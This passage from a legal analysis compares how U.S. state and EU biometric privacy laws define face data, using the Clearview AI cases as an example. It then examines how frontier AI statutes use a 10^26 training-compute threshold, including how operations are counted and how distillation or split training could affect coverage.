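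If the size of the damages had driven the definitions, narrow rulings should be concentrated in the period when every scan counted. Some of the best-known decisions on what BIPA covers fall as follows:

| Period | Damages for repeated scans | Broader rulings | Narrower rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2023 | Unsettled | *Rivera*, *Monroy*, *Hazlitt* | *Barnett*, the first *Daichendt* ruling |
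| February 2023 to August 2024 | Possible for every scan | *Delgado* (2024), *Konow*, *Brown* | *Clarke*, *Castelaz*, *Martell*, *Zellmer*, *Samsung* (trial court) |
| After August 2024 | One recovery; disputed for older cases | *Delgado* (2026), MAC Cosmetics | *Samsung* (appeal) |

The middle row partly supports the theory, but judges also read the Act broadly in those eighteen months, and two of the narrower rulings came before *Cothron*. The Seventh Circuit had itself limited the damages four months before it decided the *Samsung* appeal.

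A complete count of rulings would be better evidence than a dozen famous ones, but it would have its own problems. *Zellmer* came out less than two months before the amendment, so a change in later rulings could be due to either. High damages also attract more suits, including weak ones, so a judge may dismiss a complaint about lipstick software simply because the complaint is weak. Opinions also don't include everything that influenced a judge. A judge worried about a company's survival could justify the ruling entirely with dictionary definitions.

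Facebook and Google both settled before a judge or jury had decided, on the evidence, whether their software scanned face geometry. A company facing billions in damages may settle even if it has a good argument about the definition. Damages may therefore have affected the meaning of BIPA more by leading companies to settle before courts could rule than by influencing the rulings judges made.

### Who can enforce the frontier AI laws

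The Illinois legislature chose a different arrangement for the most advanced AI models. Only the state's attorney general, not private plaintiffs, can enforce the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A court can impose a civil penalty that depends on severity, with a maximum of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has the same limits and also relies on its attorney general. California limits penalties to $1 million, and its attorney general sues for them, but employees punished for reporting a danger can also sue.

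These sums are small for the companies concerned. Even at the $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. The possible damages in the Apple Photos case are more than 10,000 times as large. A developer might comply with a doubtful reading of the Illinois act, or pay the penalty, because long litigation over the definition would cost more.

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, as it did for White Castle. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) lists failures that can lead to a penalty, including failing to publish or send a required document and failing to have the yearly audit. Suppose a large developer wrongly concludes that the act doesn't cover its model. In one year it publishes no safety framework or transparency report, skips the audit and sends none of the four quarterly risk summaries. If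 a court treats the mistake as a single violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million. If it counts seven violations, the maximum is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other six, or $19 million in total.

Disputed terms will probably take longer to reach a judge when the attorney general is the only possible plaintiff in each state. BIPA had thousands of potential plaintiffs, and their lawyers could earn large fees, yet the first important suits over photographs came seven years after the law was enacted and *Cothron* came after fifteen. An attorney general has other work and a limited budget, and may prefer to negotiate privately with a developer, which would leave other companies with no ruling to follow.

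Once an attorney general does sue, the court may interpret the definition sooner. Judges in the BIPA cases spent years deciding whether plaintiffs had suffered a concrete injury and whether millions of people could sue together. A state suing for penalties in its own courts doesn't have to settle either question. It can also choose a case with strong facts, whereas any Illinois resident could bring the next case testing the meaning of "scan of face geometry".

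Until then, the developers' own lawyers will do most of the interpreting. From 2028, independent auditors in Illinois will have to report whether a large developer has substantially complied with the act, so they must decide what many of its terms require. But a developer that thinks its model falls outside the act will not hire an auditor, and only the attorney general can sue to enforce the act against it.

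## Texas, Washington and the European Union: other wordings compared

Legislatures outside Illinois have used different words for the same technology. Suppose a photo service stores the pictures from Anna's account on its own servers, computes a vector for every face, keeps the vectors and groups pictures whose vectors are close together. Ben appears in many of Anna's pictures but has no account, and nobody has named any of the groups.

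In Illinois, the service would probably lose the argument that photographs are exempt, and it could not rely on the *Samsung* ruling because it holds the vectors itself. It could still argue that learned numbers are not a "scan" of geometry, and that a group without a name identifies nobody. Other laws treat these points differently:

| Law | What it covers | Photographs | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
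| Illinois, 2008 | "scan of hand or face geometry" | Excluded | Disputed for identifiers |
| Texas, in force since 2009 | "record of hand or face geometry" | No exclusion | Only implied by the word "identifier" |
| Washington, 2017 | Data from "automatic measurements" of biological characteristics | Excluded, with "data generated therefrom" | "used to identify a specific individual" |
| Washington, 2023 | Data from "measurement or technological processing" of a person's characteristics | Listed, if "an identifier template can be extracted" | "identifies a consumer", alone or with other data |
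| EU privacy law, 2016 | Personal data from "specific technical processing" of a person's characteristics | Covered only after such processing | Must "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Personal data from the same kind of processing | "Facial images" are an example | Defined separately |

### Texas: a record of face geometry

Texas's *Business and Commerce Code* forbids capturing a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose without informing the person and getting consent, which need not be in writing. Its list of identifiers matches the Illinois list except that it has "record of hand or face geometry" where BIPA has "scan of hand or face geometry". A record is something kept, so a company that deletes a vector within a fraction of a second, as Facebook did with Clayton Zellmer's, would have a better defence in Texas. The photo service keeps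 its vectors, but a Texas court would still have to decide whether they represent geometry.

Google and Shutterfly could not have made their argument about photographs under the Texas definition, because it has no exclusions. But Texas also has no separate category for biometric information, which leaves open the loophole for converted data that Judge Chang thought Illinois had closed. A 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature would have copied the Illinois definition of biometric information, including its clause on derived data, but the current law does not contain that definition.

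The state's two largest cases both settled without a court ruling on the Texas definition, including whether a face vector is a record of face geometry. Texas sued Meta in 2022, thirteen years after the law took effect, and Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, a figure cited in the complaint Loevy & Loevy filed for the Chicago journalists and narrators. Google settled in 2025 for about $1.4 billion, in an agreement that also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

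### The Texas exemption for AI

Texas changed its biometric privacy law again in 2025, before any court had settled what the law meant. The older text, in FindLaw's *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier*, exempted only voiceprints held by financial institutions. Since 1 January 2026 the law has also exempted the "training, processing, or storage of biometric identifiers" as part of building, testing, distributing or offering AI models or systems. The exemption does not apply if someone uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual".

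The photo service might be able to rely on this exemption to run the feature without consent, as well as for training, because grouping Anna's pictures is arguably part of "offering" an AI system. That would depend on whether grouping pictures without names uniquely identifies anyone. The trial judge in the Samsung case thought it did not. If a Texas judge agreed, the service could keep vectors of both Anna and Ben without asking them.

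This condition depends on purpose, so it avoids the dispute in *Delgado* over what Meta could do with voice recordings but allegedly never did. A system able to name every face in Texas stays within the exemption until someone uses or deploys it for that purpose. The statute does not specify who, so if the photo service licenses its network to a shop that uses it to recognise banned customers, the service might lose an exemption it had when it trained the network.

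Another 2025 Texas bill would have attached the condition to the AI work, exempting training, processing and storage "unless performed for the purpose of" identification. That wording refers more clearly to the developer's own purpose. The enacted version is harder for developers to apply, because they may not control what a customer does later, but it prevents them from relying on an innocent purpose after the product has become an identification tool.

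Subsection (f) covers part of this problem. If a company captures an identifier to train AI and later uses it for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions, the rules on possession and destruction apply, along with the penalties. The subsection does not mention going back to ask for consent. It also refers only to the identifier, so it leaves unclear whether the law covers a network trained on Anna's face after the company deletes her vectors.

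### Washington's two definitions

Washington's 2017 law defines a biometric identifier with a general description instead of a closed list. The Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers* describes it as data from automatic measurements of biological characteristics, "such as" a fingerprint or voiceprint, that is used to identify a specific individual. Hunton's *Washington Becomes Third State to Enact Biometric Privacy Law* pointed out that the examples omit face geometry. A court could still fit a face scan under "other unique biological patterns or characteristics" without having to decide whether learned numbers are geometry.

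The photo service would nevertheless fall outside the law for several independent reasons. Its vectors are data generated from digital photographs, which the definition excludes. The service has not used them to identify a specific individual. The main duty also applies only to a company that "enrolls" an identifier for a "commercial purpose". Enrolling requires a database that matches the identifier to a specific individual, and the law limits commercial purpose to selling or disclosing identifiers for unrelated marketing. Even a service that met these conditions could comply by giving notice, without getting consent.

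The exclusion of derived data settles the dispute over photo libraries in the companies' favour, but it conflicts with the law's own examples. A voiceprint, for instance, is normally generated from an audio recording, and the exclusion covers data generated from audio recordings. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington's New Biometric Privacy Law* (2017) warned that the exclusion might remove speaker recognition from the law's coverage, depending on how courts read it. To preserve the examples, a court would have to distinguish recordings made for the measurement from recordings that already existed, which neither this statute nor BIPA does.

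The definition of "enroll" also reverses an argument that companies have made in Illinois. Facebook and Apple stressed that nobody could turn their vectors back into a face. In Washington, a company enrolls an identifier only if it converts it into a template that "cannot be reconstructed into the original output image". If a researcher found a way to reconstruct the picture, the template would be more dangerous to Anna but might no longer be covered. (A court could avoid this by insisting on the exact original picture, since a good likeness is much easier to produce.)

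In 2023 Washington adopted a much broader definition in its My Health My Data Act, which includes pictures of a face and voice recordings "from which an identifier template can be extracted". Illinois judges had to decide whether Illinois law excludes a template because it was made from a photograph. Under the Washington act, the photograph itself may be biometric data because a template could be made from it. The same wording would help someone in the position of Natalie Delgado, whose difficulty in Illinois is that "voiceprint" may not include a recording that Meta has not converted.

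Almost any clear portrait can yield a template, so this reading would cover the photo service even if it switched its face recognition off. But the definition begins with data that comes from measurement or technological processing and identifies a consumer, so a court could read it more narrowly and require a photograph to meet that description as well as the example. The court would then have to decide whether taking a digital picture is "technological processing", and whether a picture identifies Ben if the service would need another website to find his name. The phrase "in combination with other data" helps Ben's case, but it does not specify whose data count.

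Washington's 2023 My Health My Data Act treats biometric data as a kind of health information, so a holiday picture of Anna could be "consumer health data" even if it reveals nothing about her health. The act's definition of "collect" includes deriving or processing data "in any manner", which leaves less room for Samsung's winning argument about verbs. Hintze Law's *Washington My Health My Data Act* notes that the act is also not restricted to enrolled data. BCLP's *Washington My Health My Data Act FAQs* calls the act's definition of biometric data "quite a bit broader" than those in other laws.

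### The European Union: data and purpose

Article 4(14) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Recital 51, part of the explanatory text before the articles, adds that photographs count only when someone processes them by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. Anna's ordinary snapshots are therefore not biometric data, but the vectors computed from them can be, even if a court doesn't find that they contain any geometry.

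"Allow" describes a capability, so the photo service could not escape the definition merely by leaving the groups unnamed. Recital 26 helps with the *Zellmer* problem of whose capability counts, but does not fully resolve it. Under the recital, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the company "or another person" is reasonably likely to use, such as singling the person out. The service can already single Ben out among the people in Anna's library, although it cannot name him. How likely anyone is to connect the vectors to his name is a question of fact.

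Purpose matters at a later stage, under Article 9, which prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", with exceptions such as explicit consent. The photo service might therefore hold biometric data and still argue that Article 9 does not apply because it only sorts pictures. The Samsung case involved much the same dispute, but the consequences are different. Even if the service wins on Article 9, vectors that relate to identifiable people are still personal data, so it needs a legal basis for using them and must respect those people's rights to information and access. In Illinois, a company that wins on the definition has no obligations under BIPA.

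The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, so Anna can organise her own holiday pictures without asking Ben for consent. After *Samsung* and *Barnett*, it remained uncertain whether she could do the same in Illinois.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, more fully separates the definition of biometric data from the definitions of what systems do with it. Its definition of biometric data follows the GDPR's but omits the requirement that the data allow or confirm unique identification. It defines biometric identification as automated recognition that establishes a person's identity by comparing their biometric data with data stored in a database. It defines a biometric categorisation system as one that assigns people to categories based on their biometric data, unless this is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons.

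These separate terms avoid the dispute over whether an "identifier" must identify, because data can be biometric even if a system never identifies anyone. They also cover uses that fit poorly under BIPA. Estimating Anna's age from her face could be categorisation, but on Judge Gottschall's reading of BIPA, an estimate based on a photograph cannot be biometric information. Recital 16 gives a shop's product-preview filter as a possible ancillary feature, so the drafters considered virtual try-on.

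The photo service's grouping feature does not fit neatly under either operation. Putting pictures of Anna in one pile doesn't establish who she is, at least until somebody names the pile, and a pile for one person is hardly a category like age or hair colour. The service would hold biometric data under the act without clearly performing biometric identification or categorisation. (The act's rules on general-purpose models use different definitions.)

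### One face database under several laws

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects pictures of faces from public websites, computes a vector for each and lets police forces search the resulting database. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held more than 50 billion facial images by 2024. Most of the people in it have never dealt with the company.

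The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued Clearview under BIPA in 2020. According to JURIST's *Illinois court denies Clearview AI's motion to dismiss privacy lawsuit* (2021), Judge Pamela Meyerson held, like the judges in the Google and Shutterfly cases, that it makes no difference under BIPA whether a faceprint is made from a photograph or a live person. The parties settled in 2022, before she could decide from evidence what Clearview's vectors were. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* avoids that question by releasing claims about "alleged or actual" facial geometry, faceprints, facial vectors and four other names for the data.

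The settlement bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database of "alleged facial vectors", and barred access by Illinois agencies for five years. It does not restrict the company's work for federal agencies or for governments in other states. Clearview agreed to delete its older vectors, but it could compute them again while working under BIPA's exemption for government contractors. The same network would produce the same numbers from the same pictures, so the deletion mainly changed the vectors' legal position.

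Security Management's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business* reports that Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company could still sell its algorithm to businesses without the database, with consent. According to Sun and colleagues, Clearview argued more broadly to regulators that the algorithm was a neutral component separate from the stored vectors. The only evidence for this separation in their detailed account of the case is the settlement's terms. The parties negotiated those terms, so they are not a judge's finding that the law treats an algorithm and a database differently.

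The separation is technically sound, because a network without stored vectors can't identify Ben, just as Facebook's could not name Zellmer without a template. But a buyer can supply its own gallery, and the network will then identify the people in it. The separation also leaves out how Clearview trained the network. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as trained parameters and their architecture, which would place the face database in the wider system. They add that training data fall within the model's scope because the data shape its parameters. On that view, selling the algorithm separately would still leave questions about the faces used to train it.

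Under a provision now in Texas law that seems written for companies like Clearview, a picture of Ben online does not by itself count as his consent unless he made it public himself. Clearview could still argue that people consent when they post selfies publicly. More importantly, the 2025 amendment exempts AI that a company develops or deploys to investigate or prosecute people responsible for illegal activity, and this exemption lacks the condition about uniquely identifying an individual. A company that sells face searches to detectives could therefore argue that it needs nobody's consent. Washington's 2017 law would not help Ben either, because the vectors came from photographs.

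European regulators had less trouble with the definition. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in May 2024 and, according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), issued four orders that effectively require it to stop its current operations in the EU. Hunton's *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI 30.5 Million Euros* reports that the authority considered the unique codes computed from faces to be biometric data and concluded that no Article 9 exception applied. Clearview's customers use the codes to identify people, so its purpose is much clearer than the photo service's. The AI Act has since prohibited AI systems that build face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet. That ban depends on how a company gathers the pictures, so a regulator can apply it without proving that the company has identified anyone.

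In Britain, the main dispute is whether the Information Commissioner had jurisdiction to impose the £7.5 million fine that Clearview received in 2022. The Upper Tribunal considered this question in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It ruled for the Commissioner but later let Clearview appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) gives the hearing dates as 19 to 21 October 2026.

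UK data protection law can apply to a foreign company whose processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The fine may therefore depend on whether letting police search for a face counts as "monitoring", even if every vector is biometric data.

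### Wording and the right to sue

Illinois and Texas provide the best comparison of enforcement because their lists of identifiers are nearly identical. Private suits in Illinois have led to dozens of rulings on face and voice data. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation, as the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act* explains, so the state has developed little case law. Breaking the Texas law can still be expensive. Meta's $1.4 billion settlement equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations and is more than twice what Facebook paid its Illinois users.

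Companies may respond to Illinois and Texas in the same way. The Loevy & Loevy complaint alleges that Meta withholds an AI voice translation feature for its short videos only in those two states. The plaintiffs have an interest in calling this an admission, but if they are right, an attorney general who can seek a large penalty can influence a product about as much as thousands of private plaintiffs can.

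The federal lawsuits against Clearview show how much individuals can gain from a right to sue. The Seventh Circuit (2026) describes how eleven cases became one in Chicago, with BIPA claims for Illinois residents and more general claims, such as unjust enrichment, for people nationwide. The settlement in the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* had separate groups for Illinois, California, New York and Virginia, but none for Texas or Washington. People in those four states would have received far more than people elsewhere, according to MLex's *Clearview AI settlement in US privacy case vacated on appeal* (2026).

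In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement's approval because nobody had separately represented the nationwide class and the state groups (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026, *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*). Ben's vector would be the same whether he lived in Chicago or Houston. For a Houston resident, the main obstacle to a state biometric claim is that only the attorney general can bring one. Even if a Seattle resident could sue under Washington's 2017 law, they would gain little because its definition excludes data generated from photographs.

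Washington's 2023 act changed the definition and the enforcement. Consumers can sue under it, according to DataGuidance. Perkins Coie's *My Health, My Data Act Part 1* predicted that Washington might become a centre for biometric class actions. If many suits follow, their number alone won't show whether the broader wording or the new right to sue caused them.

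## Frontier AI laws that count training compute

The biometric laws describe a kind of data in words, and companies have spent years arguing that a learned vector doesn't fit the description. AI laws in California, New York and Illinois instead define the most advanced models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. To find out whether one of these AI laws covers a model, a lawyer has to total those operations.

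### The words around the number

California's SB 53 covers a foundation model if its training used computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion.

The total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behavior that scores well. AGORA's copy of the statute refers to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", wording that matters when two companies work on the same model.

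A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, so the duties can begin before training ends. According to the National Law Review, the $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers, which have the heaviest duties, uses the previous calendar year's figures and counts affiliates' revenue.

New York reached this wording in two steps. The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations only if the computing had also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul wrote when signing it that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", Davis Wright Tremaine reports. The March 2026 amendment, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition of covered models. It also replaced a compute-based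 test for large developers with a revenue-based one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, has the same compute threshold, rule on later training and $500 million tier.

The switch to revenue helps companies that spend heavily before they sell anything. A start-up with no revenue might spend $300 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have been a large developer under New York's December text, because it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing. Although the model is the same, the amended text makes the start-up an ordinary frontier developer with lighter duties.

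### Where 10^26 came from

The threshold of 10^26 training operations entered American regulation through President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order's main definition described what a model could do. The compute threshold was a stopgap that determined which models developers had to report on until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

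California legislators had meanwhile written the threshold of 10^26 operations into SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill covered models trained with more than that many operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations.

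Coverage under SB 1047 depends on chip prices as well as compute. As a rough calculation, if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. If the rent falls to $1, the same run costs $69 million and falls outside SB 1047, even though the model is the same. SB 53 has no cost test, so cheaper chips bring more developers under it by letting them afford to exceed its compute threshold.

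The training-compute threshold in SB 1047 was provisional. From January 2027, a state agency would have set the figure. The later text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* gave this job to the Government Operations Agency and kept the original definition in force if the agency did nothing. SB 53 kept the number but not the agency's power to change it. Federal officials were supposed to replace the same figure, but it is now part of the statutory definition in three states.

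### The European presumption

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower, and crossing it only creates a presumption that a model has the high-impact capabilities that Article 51 of the AI Act regulates. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Article 52 then lets the developer argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

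Article 51 also lets the Commission change the compute threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that doesn't need a new vote on the whole law.

The EU can therefore exempt a harmless model above its compute threshold and cover a dangerous one below it. California can do neither with its threshold of 10^26 operations unless the legislature amends the statute. The EU's flexibility also makes its rules less predictable. A developer whose model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train knows that the state laws don't cover it, but can't be sure that the Commission won't designate it as posing systemic risk.

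### Counting a training run

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its tokens, the pieces of text it learns from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens therefore needs

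6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

operations, which is 10% below the American line and nine times the European one. If the developer then spends 1.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model in all three states. Had the developer cut the reinforcement learning by a third, the total would have been exactly 10^26. The model would have stayed outside, because the statute requires more than that.

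A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those active parameters. A model with 4 trillion parameters, of which 500 billion are active, therefore also comes to 9 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who counted all 4 trillion would overestimate the total eightfold.

Someone who doesn't know the model's size can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. That speed depends on the numerical precision used. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, says Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The state laws count operations equally at any precision, so an investigator who knew only the number of chips and how long they ran could be wrong by that factor.

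### What a court could still interpret

Judges were able to apply "scan of face geometry" to networks that did not exist when Illinois legislators chose the phrase, but they cannot read "greater than 10^26" operations to include a model trained with 3 × 10^25, however dangerous that model is.

Courts might still read the laws narrowly. In *Zellmer*, the Ninth Circuit gave weight to the ordinary meaning of "identifier" although BIPA defined the term. In 2029, the developer of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations could similarly argue that a "frontier" model has to be near the frontier, and that its own is years behind. This argument would be weaker than Facebook's, because a court has little reason to rely on a word's ordinary meaning when the statute defines it with a precise number.

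Most disputes would probably be about what belongs in the total and who did the training.

Synthetic data, text that another model has written for use in training, could easily decide a close case. Writing a token takes only about two operations per parameter, since the model's parameters don't have to be adjusted. If the developer in the example had an older model of the same size write 25 trillion tokens, and kept the best fifth as part of its training text, the writing would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Adding all of those operations to the original 9 × 10^25 gives 1.15 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Adding only the share spent on the text the developer kept gives 9.5 × 10^25, which is below it.

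SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer could argue that generating data is different from training on it, while an attorney general could answer that generating the data "used" computing power to train the model. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation among the activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". That probably also covers synthetic text that the developer generated with the same intention but later discarded.

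Discarded training raises a similar problem. When a run goes wrong, engineers often return to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue from there. If a developer performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in all but discarded 2 × 10^25 this way, only 9 × 10^25 contributed to the finished model. SB 53's phrase "the original training run" could cover all computation from start to finish, or only the steps that led to the final parameters. The EU recital's reference to intention again favours the larger total. Under either law, a separate experiment that contributed nothing to the released model should be easier to exclude.

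With distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations might gain much of the ability of one trained with 3 × 10^26. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's December text covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost exceeded $5 million. At the prices in the earlier example, the smaller model would have cost about $42 million, so the text would have covered it. California's definition has no such clause, and New York seems to have dropped its own, since it now follows California on which models are covered.

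The distillation clause had much the same purpose as BIPA's second term, biometric information. Without such a clause, a court would have to decide whether the teacher's training counts toward the computing power used to train the distilled model. It seems unlikely to count, since SB 53 refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", and a distilled model can be a new network that shares no parameters with its teacher. The EU recital would count the operations used to generate examples with the teacher, but it doesn't mention those used to train the teacher.

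### When two companies train one model

The hardest case for the state laws is a model built on another firm's base model. For example, one company might use 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and then publish its parameters. A second company might download them and add 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

The combined total is 1.05 × 10^26. SB 53 counts the original run as well as later modifications, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But the statute describes a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither company meets that description. On a literal reading, the frontier model therefore has no frontier developer. The Samsung ruling similarly left open who, if anyone, had collected the face templates.

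A court could close the gap by treating the second company as having used the computing power that trained the base model. This would give the words "original training run" a purpose in such cases. It could also make a small firm a frontier developer after a weekend of fine-tuning a model that was just below the threshold or already above it. The word "material" gives some protection against that result, but the statute doesn't specify how much further training is material.

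Other texts set a threshold for the compute used to modify a model. SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only after 3 × 10^25 further operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. In this case the modification takes a sixth, so the second company doesn't become a provider. The first company remains responsible for its own model, which is far above the European compute threshold.

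The laws also have to deal with companies that deliberately divide the work. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention combining their compute. A company that trained its base model in one subsidiary and did the reinforcement learning in another might argue, much as Judge Chang reasoned in *Rivera*, that the legislature left this out intentionally. A judge would have good reason to reject such an obvious evasion, and could do so by finding that the parent company had trained the model through both subsidiaries.

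### Duties that depend on the model and duties that depend on the developer

Winning an argument about one model doesn't free a company from every duty. A second article in the National Law Review separates California's duties for all frontier developers from those for large ones. Most of them also concern particular models:

| Duty in California | Who owes it | Which models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
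| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | Each new or substantially modified frontier model, by the time of deployment |
| Report of a serious safety incident, normally within 15 days | Every frontier developer | The frontier model involved |
| Published safety framework | Large frontier developers | The developer's frontier models |
| Risk assessment sent to the state, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Frontier models the developer uses internally |

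A company that has trained one model above the compute threshold remains a frontier developer, because the definition has no expiry date. But it doesn't have to publish transparency reports for later models that fall below the threshold. It could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it for its own staff, and sell only a distilled version below the threshold. The state would then receive assessments of the risks from using the large model internally, but the law would require no report on the model customers use.

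A small company that trains a single model above 10^26 operations and has revenue of $100 million must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. New York's act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a company can't avoid it merely by training elsewhere.

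### Claude models below the line

In December 2026, Anthropic gave legislators a reason to doubt that a threshold of 10^26 operations still identifies the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN also quotes the remark that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification on Twitter that the figures include reinforcement learning.

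If Anthropic counted training compute as the statutes require, some of the world's most capable models in 2026 were not "frontier models" under California law. That condition may not hold, because it is unclear from the public figures how a court would treat synthetic data or distillation. Nesov, an outsider, speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 may owe part of its ability to distillation from Mythos, a larger Anthropic model. If that is true, New York's abandoned clause might have covered a model that the present definition leaves out.

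Anthropic may still be a large frontier developer. Nesov points out that a statement about "most" models is consistent with its largest ones, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. One such model would be enough to bring the company under the law, though the duties that depend on a particular model could still not apply to the others. In the EU, the presumption would not cover a Claude model trained with less than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

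The disclosure also shows how little outsiders can check. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the legal line, and responded to Kaplan's post by considering what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that, which would be below the line. Someone who had relied on the earlier estimate would have been sure that the models were covered. An attorney general with the power to demand documents could check more accurately, but would first need a reason to suspect that a model was over the line.

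### Falling compute for the same ability

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

in two. A model as capable as one that is only just covered today would then be far below the American line. It would fall below the European one after about fifteen months.

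Sixfold is an average, and a developer's gain may vary with the task and the size of the model. A smaller gain would only delay the result. If the gain were threefold a year, the two-year figure would be 1.1 × 10^25, about a ninth of the American threshold.

Whether this is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. If legislators want to cover every model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, they have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, because the danger comes from what a model can do. But they may have to raise it as the most advanced developers use more compute if they want to monitor only those few developers, who will meet new dangers first. California's legislature chose the second aim for now. In its findings, as reproduced by AGORA, it acknowledged that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" might pose significant catastrophic risk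 in future and need further legislation.

Kaplan's disclosure poses a problem even for the second aim, because some of the models that fell below the compute threshold were at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

### The case for a crude number

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training starts. The developer has to plan the model's size and the amount of training text anyway, and can quickly calculate the compute from those two numbers. If the definition depends on what a model can do, the developer can't be sure whether it applies until the model has been trained and tested. By then the developer may have missed duties that should have begun during training.

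Training compute also tracks cost reasonably well. At the prices assumed earlier, using more than 10^26 operations costs at least $100 million, so the laws spare universities and small firms without a separate exemption.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, described training compute as the most attractive cost-based threshold, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. It also expressed scepticism about general thresholds based on developer size. SB 53 combines compute with a threshold of this kind, the developer's revenue, which determines who has the heavier duties.

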